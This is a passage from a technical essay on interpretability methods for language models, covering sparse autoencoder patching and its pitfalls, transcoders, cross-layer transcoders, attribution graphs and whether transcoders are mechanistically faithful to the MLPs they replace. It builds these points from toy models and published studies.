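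That is possible, but it depends on how the random latents were chosen. The paper's results section describes them as latents that the worked examples activate, but its methods section describes drawing them from the full dictionary. That dictionary has at least 10,240 latents for this model, so 20 drawn at random would mostly be inactive in both runs. Copying a 0 over a 0 changes nothing, so any large gain would have to come from something else. One candidate is the SAE's error term, since the paper describes decoding the patched latents and passing on the result without adding the error back. The two kinds of prompt also had separately trained SAEs, so latent 17 in one has no particular relation to latent 17 in the other. I would therefore not take the result as evidence that particular latents carry the reasoning.

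The other study concerns Geneformer and scGPT, two transformers whose input is the activity of genes in a single cell rather than words. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) labelled each latent by the known functions of the genes that activate it most. He then set 50 latents to 0, one at a time, in Geneformer's residual stream after layer 11. The logits changed by −0.116 on average for genes that matched the latent's label and by −0.005 for other genes. A companion study had found no effect on behaviour from ablating whole attention heads or MLP layers.

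The two averages make the latents look more specific than they typically were. One latent, for the mitotic spindle, had an on-target change of −2.799, nearly half of the net total for all 50. Its off-target change was −0.367, larger in size than the net total for all 50, so increases and decreases for the other latents must have partly cancelled out. The median latent affected its own genes 2.36 times as much as other genes, and 30 of the 50 exceeded a ratio of 2. In scGPT the median was 0.98 and none exceeded 2, though Kendiukhov had to run that test with the same made-up activity level for every gene. His procedure also replaces the activation with the decoder's output, which captures 81.6% of the variance at that layer. The measured effect of an ablation therefore includes the loss of the other 18.4%, unless the comparison run also went through the SAE.

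Kendiukhov infers from this contrast that the model's computations lie in directions of the residual stream and not in individual heads or MLPs. A simpler explanation is that several ordinary heads and MLPs can supply the same signal. Ablating a latent in the residual stream removes the signal whichever components supplied it, whereas ablating one component lets the others make up for the loss, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

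### Labels, splitting and absorption

A successful patch shows that adding $v_i$ to the activation has an effect, but the latent's label usually comes from the texts on which the latent is most active. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) distinguishes what a latent reads, which depends on its encoder weights, from what it writes, which depends on its decoder direction. A label can accurately describe what a latent reads and still be a poor guide to what it writes.

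Automatic labels can also simply be wrong. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped latents in Gemma 2 2B that were active together. None of the groups from prompts about Spain contained a latent whose label mentioned Spain, and some groups for the word "beautiful" included latents labelled as being about Scotland. Yet the groups worked well in interventions. When the researchers suppressed the group for one country and amplified the group for another, the model gave the second country's capital, currency or language 96% of the time on average. The equivalent swaps succeeded 75% of the time for words to translate and 48% for verbs to transform. Deng and colleagues identified many of these groups by what happened when they ablated them, which is a reasonable response to bad labels. (They too passed on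 the decoder's output without the error term.)

A label that fits most examples may still fail in particular cases. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents for the first letter of a word, because the right answer is always known. The milder of the two problems they observed is feature splitting, where several latents share a concept. In one SAE, one latent responded to words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another to words beginning with a capital "L". The researchers don't consider this necessarily harmful, since both latents are easy to find and the finer distinction is sometimes useful. But patching only one of them may understate the concept's effect.

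In feature absorption, a latent for a specific word also encodes a general feature, and the latent for the general feature does not activate on that word. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 2B that appeared to mean "starts with S" but did not activate on the word "short". A latent for variants of "short" activated instead, and ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. The effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent, so the latent for "short" was also encoding the first letter.

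The training objective encourages this because it penalizes the total strength of the latents. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions $s$ and $w$ of length 1, so that the activation on "short" is $s+w$. Two separate latents represent it with a strength of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single latent with direction $(s+w)/\sqrt2$ represents it equally well with a strength of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. Merging the two lowers the penalty whenever the specific feature always comes with the general one. In a toy model with four features, an SAE recovered all four perfectly when they were independent, but absorbed one when another depended on it.

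Absorption can make patching results misleading in two ways. Patching the "starts with S" latent on the word "short" would have no effect, which might suggest that the model doesn't use the first letter there. Patching the "short" latent would change the spelling answer, which one wouldn't expect from the latent's label. The same problem could arise with grammatical number. "Children" is always plural, so a latent for that word might absorb plurality.

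Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably misses some cases, because it counts only those where a single latent dominates. However, absorption doesn't lose the information, since the reconstruction can still be perfect, and researchers can still measure a concept's effect by patching all the relevant latents together. Chanin and colleagues also suggest that researchers might use absorption to discover which features imply others.

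### Different latents from different training runs

If an SAE found the model's own features, retraining it should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. With 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared across runs. This instability appeared in three language models and several kinds of SAE, and TopK SAEs were less stable than the standard kind. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

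The best defence comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026). *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* estimates, for each latent, the probability that a similar one would appear in another run. The stable latents carried most of the signal that matters for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. They also reflected low-dimensional subspaces that recurred across runs, though each run divided these subspaces differently. For instance, if a model uses a plane with no preferred axes, two SAEs may describe it with different pairs of directions.

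Low overlap between SAEs doesn't make every latent arbitrary, but a researcher should check whether an important latent reappears in a second SAE. If it doesn't, the patch still had a real effect, but the subspace may be a better candidate for the model's feature than the single direction.

### Causal effects in the error term

Adding the error term back makes the patch of a latent accurate but leaves part of the activation unexplained, and that part can matter even when it is small. In the example at the start, the error term makes up 1/14, or about 7%, of the squared length of the clean activation, yet patching it alone recovers 40% of the logit difference. In the first version of their paper, Marks and colleagues (2024) reported that error terms accounted for 1–15% of the variance of activations in Pythia 70M, and that removing only those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

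Larger SAEs may not solve the problem. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) discusses evidence that the error falls towards a constant above 0 as the number of latents grows. It also reports that a linear function of the activation can predict a large fraction of the error vector, which means that much of the error has a structure that some other method might describe.

Marks and colleagues keep error terms as nodes to show how much of a behaviour the latents leave out. They found that these nodes tended to account for less of the total effect when the SAEs were better. This is a fair reason to include error terms, but a circuit in which they have the largest effects is still closer to a component-level explanation than a feature-level one.

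### Comparison with supervised dictionaries

All these problems are hard to measure without knowing which features an SAE ought to find. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, addressed this by building a dictionary with known labels for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They described each sentence by three attributes: the indirect object's name, the subject's name, and which of the two comes first. The vector for a value of an attribute is the average activation over sentences with that value, minus the overall average. For example,

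$$u_{IO=Mary} = E[a \mid IO = Mary] - E[a], \qquad a \approx E[a] + u_{IO} + u_S + u_{Pos}.$$

To change the indirect object from "Mary" to "Anna", one subtracts the vector for "Mary" and adds the one for "Anna". The researchers compared SAEs with this dictionary in three ways, always intervening on groups of heads from the known circuit:

- **Sufficiency.** They replaced the activations with their reconstructions and checked whether the model could still do the task.
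- **Necessity.** They kept only the average activation and the error term. If the dictionary has captured what the model uses, performance should fall as far as it does with the average alone.
- **Control.** They removed one latent and added another, and checked whether the model predicted the same token as it did after a patch from a sentence with the attribute actually changed.

Standard SAEs trained on IOI sentences did well on sufficiency and necessity but were much worse than the supervised dictionary at control. Newer kinds, especially TopK SAEs, nearly matched the dictionary at control. SAEs trained on general web text did poorly on sufficiency and necessity, and the standard ones were even worse at control than those trained on IOI sentences. As a check, Makelov and colleagues froze an SAE's decoder directions at their random starting values. This made control much worse, so the learned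 directions contain something useful.

The researchers defend SAEs by arguing that latents needn't correspond one to one with human attributes to be useful for controlling a model. Many latents did closely match an attribute or a combination of attributes, but edits tended to work better when the researchers picked latents by how close they brought the activation to its target than when they picked them by label. The TopK SAEs' success also relied on favourable conditions, because they were trained on the task's own sentences with exactly three active latents, one for each attribute in the supervised dictionary. Someone investigating an unfamiliar behaviour wouldn't know how many attributes to allow for.

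### Latents that combine features the model has not combined

Makelov and colleagues also warn that an SAE could have a separate latent for every combination of the three attributes. Any edit would then succeed by swapping one such latent for another, even though the SAE had not separated the attributes. They guarded against this by measuring how much of the activation each edit removed.

The same possibility affects claims about computation. Take the toy model in which an MLP computes "$a$ and $b$" from two inputs, and suppose that a researcher trains an SAE on the MLP's input, $(a,b)$. With three latents, the SAE can represent every input using at most one of them:

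$$f_1 = ReLU(a-b), \qquad f_2 = ReLU(b-a), \qquad f_3 = \sqrt2\,ReLU(a+b-1).$$

The three latents have directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The third is active only when $a$ and $b$ are both 1, so its label would be "$a$ and $b$". Patching it from $(1,1)$ into a run on $(0,0)$ changes the MLP's input to $(1,1)$ and raises the logit difference from 0 to 4, a full recovery. The reconstruction is perfect, so the error term doesn't explain this result. But the latent is computed from the MLP's input, before the MLP has run, and the ReLU that combined $a$ with $b$ to produce it is part of the SAE, not the model.

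Training the SAE on the MLP's output avoids this mistake, but patching its latents still can't distinguish the computing model from the copying model, because their MLP outputs are identical. With an SAE on the residual stream, any earlier component might have written the latent's direction. A successful SAE patch, with the error term kept and the label checked, is therefore evidence that the model uses the feature at that point, but not that the component there computes it.

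## Transcoder features and what an MLP computes

Suppose a researcher trains one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on an MLP's input and another on its output. In the agreement example, the first SAE might have latents for "this noun is the subject" and "this noun is plural", and the second might have one for "the subject is plural". The two SAEs describe the MLP's input and output, but not how the MLP computes the output from the input.

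Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that filling this gap by tracing the connection through the MLP's neurons is rarely practical, because an SAE latent's direction tends to combine a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Patching an input latent and watching an output latent avoids the neurons, but shows the effect on only one prompt at a time. If a latent for Polish surnames activates an output latent on one prompt, it might still have no effect on other prompts, or a latent for English surnames might activate the same output latent on another prompt.

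In the toy model where the MLP computes $m = ReLU(a+b-1)$, switching $b$ from 0 to 1 raises $m$ by 1 if $a$ is 1 and has no effect if $a$ is 0. The average effect over the two cases is 0.5, which matches neither case. The rule that both inputs must be on can't be inferred from any one of these three numbers.

### Replacing the MLP with a sparse one

A transcoder, which learns the whole map from the MLP's input $x$ to its output, is itself an MLP with one hidden layer, but this layer is much wider than the original and mostly inactive:

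$$z_i = ReLU(r_i\cdot x + b_i), \qquad TC(x) = b_{dec} + \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$. Its encoder vector $r_i$ determines what it responds to, and its decoder vector $d_i$ is what it adds to the output. Training minimises

$$\lVert MLP(x) - TC(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i.$$

A transcoder's loss differs from an SAE's only in its target, which is the MLP's output for the input vector rather than the vector itself. In the toy model, one latent with $r = (1,1)$, $b_i = -1$ and $d = 1$ produces that output exactly. This latent combines $a$ and $b$, and a researcher can inspect it. Unlike an SAE latent's ReLU, its ReLU stands in for the MLP's own, but that doesn't establish that the two work the same way.

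Transcoders seem to sacrifice little interpretability or accuracy compared with SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random transcoder latents and 50 random SAE latents from Pythia 410M and looked for patterns in the texts that activated each one, without knowing which type it was. They found a clear pattern for 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents. When they put the reconstructions into GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, transcoders preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs of the same sparsity. They had chosen the learning rate using only transcoders, so better-tuned SAEs might have matched them.

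### The contribution of one latent to another

The main benefit comes from having transcoders in several layers. Take latent $k$ in a later layer. Before its ReLU, its value is

$$h_k = r_k\cdot x' + b_k,$$

where $x'$ is the residual stream at that layer. Because the stream is a sum, $h_k$ is one too, with a term for the token's embedding and one for each earlier component. The term for an earlier MLP at the same position is $r_k\cdot MLP(x)$. If the transcoder for that MLP is accurate, one can substitute it:

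$$r_k\cdot MLP(x) \approx r_k\cdot b_{dec} + \sum_i z_i\,(d_i\cdot r_k).$$

The direct contribution of the earlier latent $i$ is therefore

$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot r_k).$$

The first factor depends on the prompt, but the second depends only on the trained weights, so one can calculate it without running the model.

For example, suppose a later latent has a bias of −1. Latent A has an activation of 3 and a fixed weight of 0.5 to the later latent, so it contributes 1.5. On its own, that would activate the later latent at 0.5. But latent B has an activation of 2 and a fixed weight of −0.4, so it contributes −0.8. The total is then −0.3, and the later latent stays at 0. A makes a positive contribution whenever it is active, but whether the later latent activates also depends on its other inputs.

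Latents can also act on later positions through an attention head. If the head at position $t$ gives weight $a_{ts}$ to position $s$, the contribution of a latent at $s$ is

$$z_i\,a_{ts}\,(r_k\cdot W_O W_V d_i).$$

The product in brackets is again fixed. The attention weight varies with the input, but the formula takes it as given, so it can show what a head moved but not why the head attended there. The formula also treats the normalisation before each MLP as a fixed rescaling, although the scale depends on the whole residual stream. It ignores the transcoder's errors and any effect that passes through a third latent. To include these indirect effects, Dunefsky and colleagues work backwards from a latent to its largest contributors, then to the contributors of those, keeping only the most important at each step.

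They tested how much one can learn this way with "blind" case studies, in which they picked a random latent in layer 8 of GPT-2 small and tried to work out its meaning without seeing any of the text that activated it. Instead, they used the fixed weights between each word's embedding and the first layer's latents. One latent's contributors responded to semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket, so the researchers predicted that it responded to semicolons in academic citations. The texts that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

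### Greater-than in GPT-2 small

The best task for comparing components with transcoder latents is one that Hanna, Liu and Variengien designed for GPT-2 small in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023). After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a sensible continuation is any two-digit number above 32. They measured performance as the total probability of years after the start year minus the total probability of the other years. This difference averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts.

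They used path patching, with corrupted prompts in which the start year ended in "01". A component that normally favours years after 32 would then favour years after 01, most of which are also after 32 but some of which are too early. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 had the largest direct effects on the output, together with head 9.1. The researchers then found seven heads that carry the start year to these MLPs. When only this circuit received the real prompt and everything else received the "01" version, performance was 72.7%, or 89% of the original. When the circuit received the "01" version and everything else received the real prompt, performance fell to −36.6%.

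To see what each component contributes, the researchers multiplied its output by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. The two heads they illustrate raise the logit of the start year more than that of any other token. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years after it, and MLP 11 raises those of roughly the next 50. This is unusually good evidence for a component-level study, because it suggests that the MLPs receive the start year as a single value and output a comparison with it. As a group, these MLPs probably compute "greater than the start year".

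The role of any single MLP is less clear, because Hanna and colleagues found that the four MLPs depend heavily on each other. By the time MLP 10 runs, MLP 9 has already added a vector that favours the later years, so MLP 10 might be making its own comparison, sharpening an existing one, or mostly passing it on.

Hanna and colleagues also looked inside the MLPs and found, according to Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, that particular neurons work together to suppress years before the start year and promote years after it. Dunefsky and colleagues compared this neuron-level description with one based on transcoder latents, using all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17". They focused on the latents in MLP 10 whose activation varied most across the prompts. Each of the top three responds to start years in a certain range and raises the logits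 of the years that follow. The MLP would then compare years by summing several coarse rules, such as "if the start year is in the thirties, favour the forties and above".

Dunefsky and colleagues found support for this account in the fixed weights, which they traced back from these latents, through head 9.1, to latents in the first layer. Two-digit numbers were among the tokens that most strongly activated those first-layer latents, even though they make up only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

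The researchers then ranked the 100 most variable latents and the 100 most variable neurons, kept the top $k$ of each, and set the rest to 0. A handful of latents recovered most of the model's performance, while neurons needed a much larger $k$ to match it. But performance fell sharply when they added the 24th latent, which raises all the years about equally. They plotted a second curve without it, which makes the latents look better, but they chose to exclude it after seeing the result. Setting a neuron to 0 also removes its average contribution, whereas a transcoder can store the average output in $b_{dec}$, which the ablation leaves unchanged. So part of the neurons' disadvantage may come from the type of ablation.

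Goodfire repeated the exercise with a different kind of transcoder and got different results. Its most influential latent, in layer 8, promotes large years, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the start year, so it promotes 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another latent is active only for start years from 6 to 14 and promotes years from about 10 to 30. The latents came from a graph for a single prompt, with a start year of 1711, which explains why they suit that prompt so well. Still, two sparse descriptions of the same few MLPs can divide the computation differently, and a researcher who had seen only one might have mistaken its latents for the model's own steps.

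### Weights that exist by accident

A wiring diagram for the whole model would be better than an explanation of one prompt, but the fixed weights between latents don't easily provide one. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, while Goodfire's transcoders for it have 49,152 latents in every layer. These latents can't all write in perpendicular directions, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, whether or not the connection does anything useful. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the useless or harmful weights interference weights.

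In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) identified such weights in a trained transformer with one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 latents and wrote out all of the roughly 331 million fixed weights between tokens, positions, latents and output logits. They scored each weight on effectiveness, an estimate of how much the output probabilities would change without it, and helpfulness, the amount the model's average loss would rise without it. A harmful weight therefore has negative helpfulness.

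The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any output raises the prediction of "utions". In the training data "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only make predictions worse. It does little damage because other parts of the model outweigh it. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size put "E" second, and the other top entries were all plausible endings in capital letters.

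The largest weights are sometimes helpful. For a latent that responds to Chinese text, they pointed to pieces of Chinese characters. They were misleading for another latent, which is active on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive weights came from positions in the text, and reading only those would have made it look like a position detector, but an opposite signal through attention nearly cancelled them. The weight from the line-break token was small and hard to find among many others. The latent mainly depends on what attention brings in, and strong negative weights from other kinds of blank space stop it from activating there.

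Filtering out the ineffective weights helps, but not enough to leave a readable diagram. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a total of about 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. In a random sample, however, 47.6% of all weights were helpful on average. Even a strict count leaves tens of millions of useful weights in a one-layer model. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of the weights would account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but finding them requires measuring the helpfulness of every weight, which takes a lot of computation even in a model this small.

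Turner and colleagues suspect that a better set of latents would give a sparser diagram. They may be right, since some of their transcoder's latents had several meanings, and nobody knows how these proportions change in a deep model. For now, a large fixed weight between two latents is a hypothesis about how the model works. Dunefsky and colleagues' result for two-digit numbers is convincing because the same connections were important on actual prompts.

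### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

Olah and colleagues say they study one prompt at a time mainly to avoid interference weights. On a single prompt most latents are inactive, and an inactive latent contributes nothing, however large its weights. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed this approach into a method for drawing the computation behind one prediction.

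They use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose latents read the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP, then

$$a^\ell = JumpReLU(W_{enc}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'\le\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

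JumpReLU leaves values above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the others to 0. All layers are trained together, to minimise

$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat y^\ell - y^\ell\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_\ell\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^\ell\rVert\,a_i^\ell\big),$$

where $y^\ell$ is the true MLP output and $W_{dec,i}^\ell$ contains all the decoder vectors of latent $i$. The function tanh levels off at 1, so a very active latent costs little more than a moderately active one.

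Writing to several layers makes the resulting graphs much simpler. If five MLPs in a row strengthen the same signal, a separate transcoder for each layer would need a chain of five latents, but a CLT can use one. For the same reason, a CLT isn't suited to identifying which of the five MLPs computes the signal, since it may attribute a later MLP's output to a latent at the first layer.

Replacing all the MLPs with the CLT gives a replacement model. For the largest CLT trained on an 18-layer model, with 10 million latents, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues measured this only on tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones. Even so, the replacement model misses a great deal. Errors build up because each layer works from the slightly wrong output of the layers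 below. Goodfire's CLT for GPT-2 small reached 59%.

To explain a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They add the error term back at every layer and position, and fix the attention weights and normalisation at the values they had in the original run. The replacement model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly. The construction guarantees this agreement, so it isn't evidence that the latents are right.

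Once attention and normalisation are fixed, the thresholds of the latents are the only nonlinearity left, and the latent-to-latent formula applies to the whole network. An attribution graph displays the result. Its nodes are the active latents, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the likeliest outputs. The edge from node $s$ to node $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the direct routes from $s$ to $t$, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The edges into a latent add up to its value before the threshold. Error terms have no incoming edges, since nothing in the graph explains them.

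The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Ameisen and colleagues then group similar latents by hand. In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents that promote each word's first letter, and from there to latents that promote "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show.

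Attribution graphs can also contain interference weights. The formula removes a connection only when the first latent is inactive, so an accidental weight between two active latents still appears as an edge. That weight does affect the second latent, even if the model would perform better without it.

The graph describes a replacement model, so it needs testing in the original model. For example, the graph for a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas might have a path from "Dallas" through latents for Texas to "Austin". If the original model uses this path, suppressing the Texas latents and activating those for California should change the answer to "Sacramento". We would not expect that change if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Ameisen and colleagues report that such interventions mostly had the kind of effects they predicted from their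 graphs, with some deviations.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit", and latents for that word were active before the model began the second line. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) consider this the first causal evidence of this kind of planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, because intervening on those latents changed both the last word and the words leading up to it.

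A successful swap is good evidence that the model uses the state, or the planned word, at that point (claim 3). It doesn't test which component computed the state from the city.

### Patching a transcoder latent

Hanna and Ameisen describe the usual way to carry out such an intervention. The researcher computes the latents $z$ from the MLP's input, changes them to $z'$, and adds the decoded difference to the true output of the MLP:

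$$y_{patched} = MLP(x) + W_{dec}(z' - z).$$

Patching a single latent from another run replaces $z_i$ with its value in that run, $z_i'$, which changes the MLP's output by $(z_i'-z_i)\,d_i$. As with an SAE latent patched with the error term kept, the approximation error doesn't change, and the patch can't distinguish computing from copying.

Hanna and Ameisen used this patch to study a task close to subject–verb agreement, in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should output "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The largest model usually did this correctly, while the smallest always output "a". In all the models they examined, they found latents for the coming noun that were active before the article.

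Setting these latents to 0 made the models worse at predicting "an", and multiplying them by 5 where a model had failed made its predictions much better. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which the models favour anyway. Multiplying random active latents by 5 didn't help. The researchers then repeated the interventions while holding all the other latents fixed. The effects became much weaker, and multiplying the latents hurt predictions as often as it helped. So the "accountant" latents work largely by activating other latents, which promote "a" or "an".

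That last experiment is a useful addition to an ordinary patch because it separates a latent's direct effect from its effect through other latents. It rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the direction for "accountant" happens to raise the logit of "an" directly.

In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used similar patches to study how Qwen-3 models store and retrieve facts about a user. They compared the ten latents that appeared most often in their graphs with random latents active at the same layers and position, which is a much fairer control than random latents from the whole dictionary. In the 4-billion-parameter model, removing the ten latents for extracting a fact lowered the probability of the model's own answer by 0.70 more than removing random ones did. In the 8-billion-parameter model the difference was 0.22, but it rose to 0.36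 when they removed 100 latents. A small effect from a few latents can therefore mean that a larger model spreads the same computation over more latents.

Mao and colleagues also copied a group of late-layer latents in the 8-billion-parameter model from one example to another. When both examples involved the same operation, this changed the model's top prediction in 110 of 200 cases. Copying control latents never changed it. The model never switched to the answer from the other example. They conclude that the latents carry some information about the context but not the answer itself. The claim about context is harder to establish than the claim about the answer, because a mismatched activation could also change a prediction just by disrupting it.

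### Testing the MLP's input and its latents together

To support the claim that an MLP computes a feature (claim 4), a researcher has to change what the MLP reads. Transcoders make this test more precise, because they suggest which inputs to change and which part of the output to watch. Suppose a transcoder latent appears to stand for "$a$ and $b$", and the prompt has $a=1$ and $b=0$:

1. Run the model and save the MLP's input $x$, its output and its latents.
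2. Switch $b$ on in a copy of $x$, but leave any direction that already encodes "$a$ and $b$" at its old value. Call the result $x'$.
3. Run the original MLP on $x'$ and let the rest of the model continue with its new output. The residual stream itself stays unchanged, so $b$ can affect the answer only through this MLP.
4. Repeat the third step, but subtract the latent's share of the change, $(z_i' - z_i)\,d_i$, from the MLP's output.

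If the MLP computes "$a$ and $b$" and the latent represents it, the logit difference should rise in the third step and return to its old value in the fourth. In the copying model, where an earlier layer supplies $e$ = "$a$ and $b$", the third step should have no effect.

The transcoder can't replace the original MLP in this test. In normal use, $e$ equals 1 exactly when $a$ and $b$ both do. A transcoder for the copying model could therefore learn a latent that reads $e$, or one that calculates $ReLU(a+b-1)$ for itself. Both reproduce the MLP's output perfectly on every normal input, with the same latent activations, so the training loss gives no reason to prefer either. The test distinguishes them:

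| After switching $b$ on with $e$ held at 0 | Computing model | Copying model, latent reads $e$ | Copying model, latent reads $a+b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent's activation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Original MLP's output | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit difference | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit difference, latent's change subtracted | 0 | 0 | −4 |

In the last column, the latent responds as if the MLP had combined $a$ and $b$, but the MLP did nothing. A researcher who looked only at the transcoder, or at an attribution graph built from it, would wrongly conclude that this MLP computes the feature.

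The gating model, where the MLP only passes on $b$, would again reach a logit difference of 4 in the third step. But we could identify this model from the latent, which would be active whenever $b$ is 1, even when $a$ is 0.

The same test could settle what MLP 10 does in the greater-than task. The researcher would run a prompt with the start year 1701 but give MLP 10 the output that head 9.1 produces for 1732, keeping the rest of MLP 10's input, including the outputs of MLPs 8 and 9, as it was for 1701. If MLP 10 then favours years after 32, and the latents for that range account for the change, it is making the comparison itself. If it responds only when the outputs of the earlier MLPs change too, it depends on a comparison they have already begun.

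## Whether a transcoder uses the same mechanism as the MLP

The copying model showed that a transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output perfectly and still respond differently when someone changes the input. A replacement is mechanistically faithful if it reaches its output by the same mechanism as the part it replaces. Three more common measurements don't establish this:

- Low reconstruction error means that the transcoder's output is close to the MLP's on average, on text like its training data.
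- Matching outputs means that the whole replacement model predicts the same tokens as the original. A local replacement model does so by construction.
- Circuit faithfulness tests whether the chosen parts are enough for a behaviour, not whether a transcoder describes correctly how they work.

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note he presents as preliminary, Olah (2025) thinks researchers underestimated how much changed when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what an activation contains. If its latents are understandable and add up to the activation, the description is valid, even if another description would be equally valid. A transcoder describes a computation, so it can have understandable latents and low error but still be wrong about how the MLP computes its output.

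This contrast makes SAEs look slightly better than they are, because the SAE trained on the toy MLP's input combined $a$ and $b$ before the MLP did.

### A latent that memorises a data point

Olah's example is a layer that outputs the absolute value of each input:

$$y_i = |x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(-x_i).$$

Two neurons per coordinate do this exactly, so the true mechanism is known. Each coordinate of a training input has a fixed probability of being a random number between −1 and 1, and is otherwise 0. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly those two neurons per coordinate.

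Olah then made a share of the training inputs identical, each equal to $p = (1,1,1,0,0,\ldots)$. The transcoder learned an extra latent that recognises this input and writes it to the output:

$$p\cdot ReLU(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b).$$

The latents for the first three coordinates rotated so that they no longer activated on $p$.

With $\lambda = 2$ and $b = 5$, the extra latent's activation on $p$ is $2\cdot 3 - 5 = 1$, so it outputs $(1,1,1,0,\ldots)$, which is correct. It activates only if the first three coordinates add up to more than 2.5. Even when all three are random numbers between −1 and 1, this happens only once in 384 inputs, so the latent rarely interferes with anything else.

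A memorising latent forms only if the training data repeats a point and the training objective rewards sparsity. Memorising does not improve accuracy, because the exact solution already has no error on any input. But the exact solution uses three active latents on the repeated point $p$, while the memorising solution uses one. If $p$ makes up 5% of the data, as in one of Olah's runs, memorising it reduces the average number of active latents per input by 0.1. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, the product of the two determined whether memorising latents appeared.

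A latent like this would be correct if the MLP itself had memorised $p$. Language models very likely memorise some of their training data, so we can't tell from a latent for, say, a widely copied software licence whether the model or the transcoder memorised it.

### Comparing Jacobians

The two mechanisms give different outputs when the input changes slightly. If the first coordinate of $p$ drops to 0.9, the MLP's first three outputs become $(0.9, 1, 1)$. The memorising latent's activation drops to $2\cdot 2.9 - 5 = 0.8$, so the transcoder outputs $(0.8, 0.8, 0.8)$, provided its other latents stay inactive.

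The Jacobian is the matrix of all such responses. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. At $p$, the Jacobians for the first three coordinates are

$$J_{MLP} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{TC} = \begin{pmatrix}2&2&2\\2&2&2\\2&2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the MLP each output depends only on its own input, whereas in the transcoder every output depends on all three. Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between these matrices to the training loss:

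$$\lVert J_{MLP} - J_{TC}\rVert_F^2.$$

Here the difference is 27. Other values of $\lambda$ reduce it, but never below 2, so a transcoder that relies on the memorising latent at $p$ can't avoid the penalty.

Olah also has a more general reason for using the Jacobian. For an MLP with ReLU neurons it equals

$$J(x) = \sum_{u\ active} w_u\,(w^{in}_u)^T,$$

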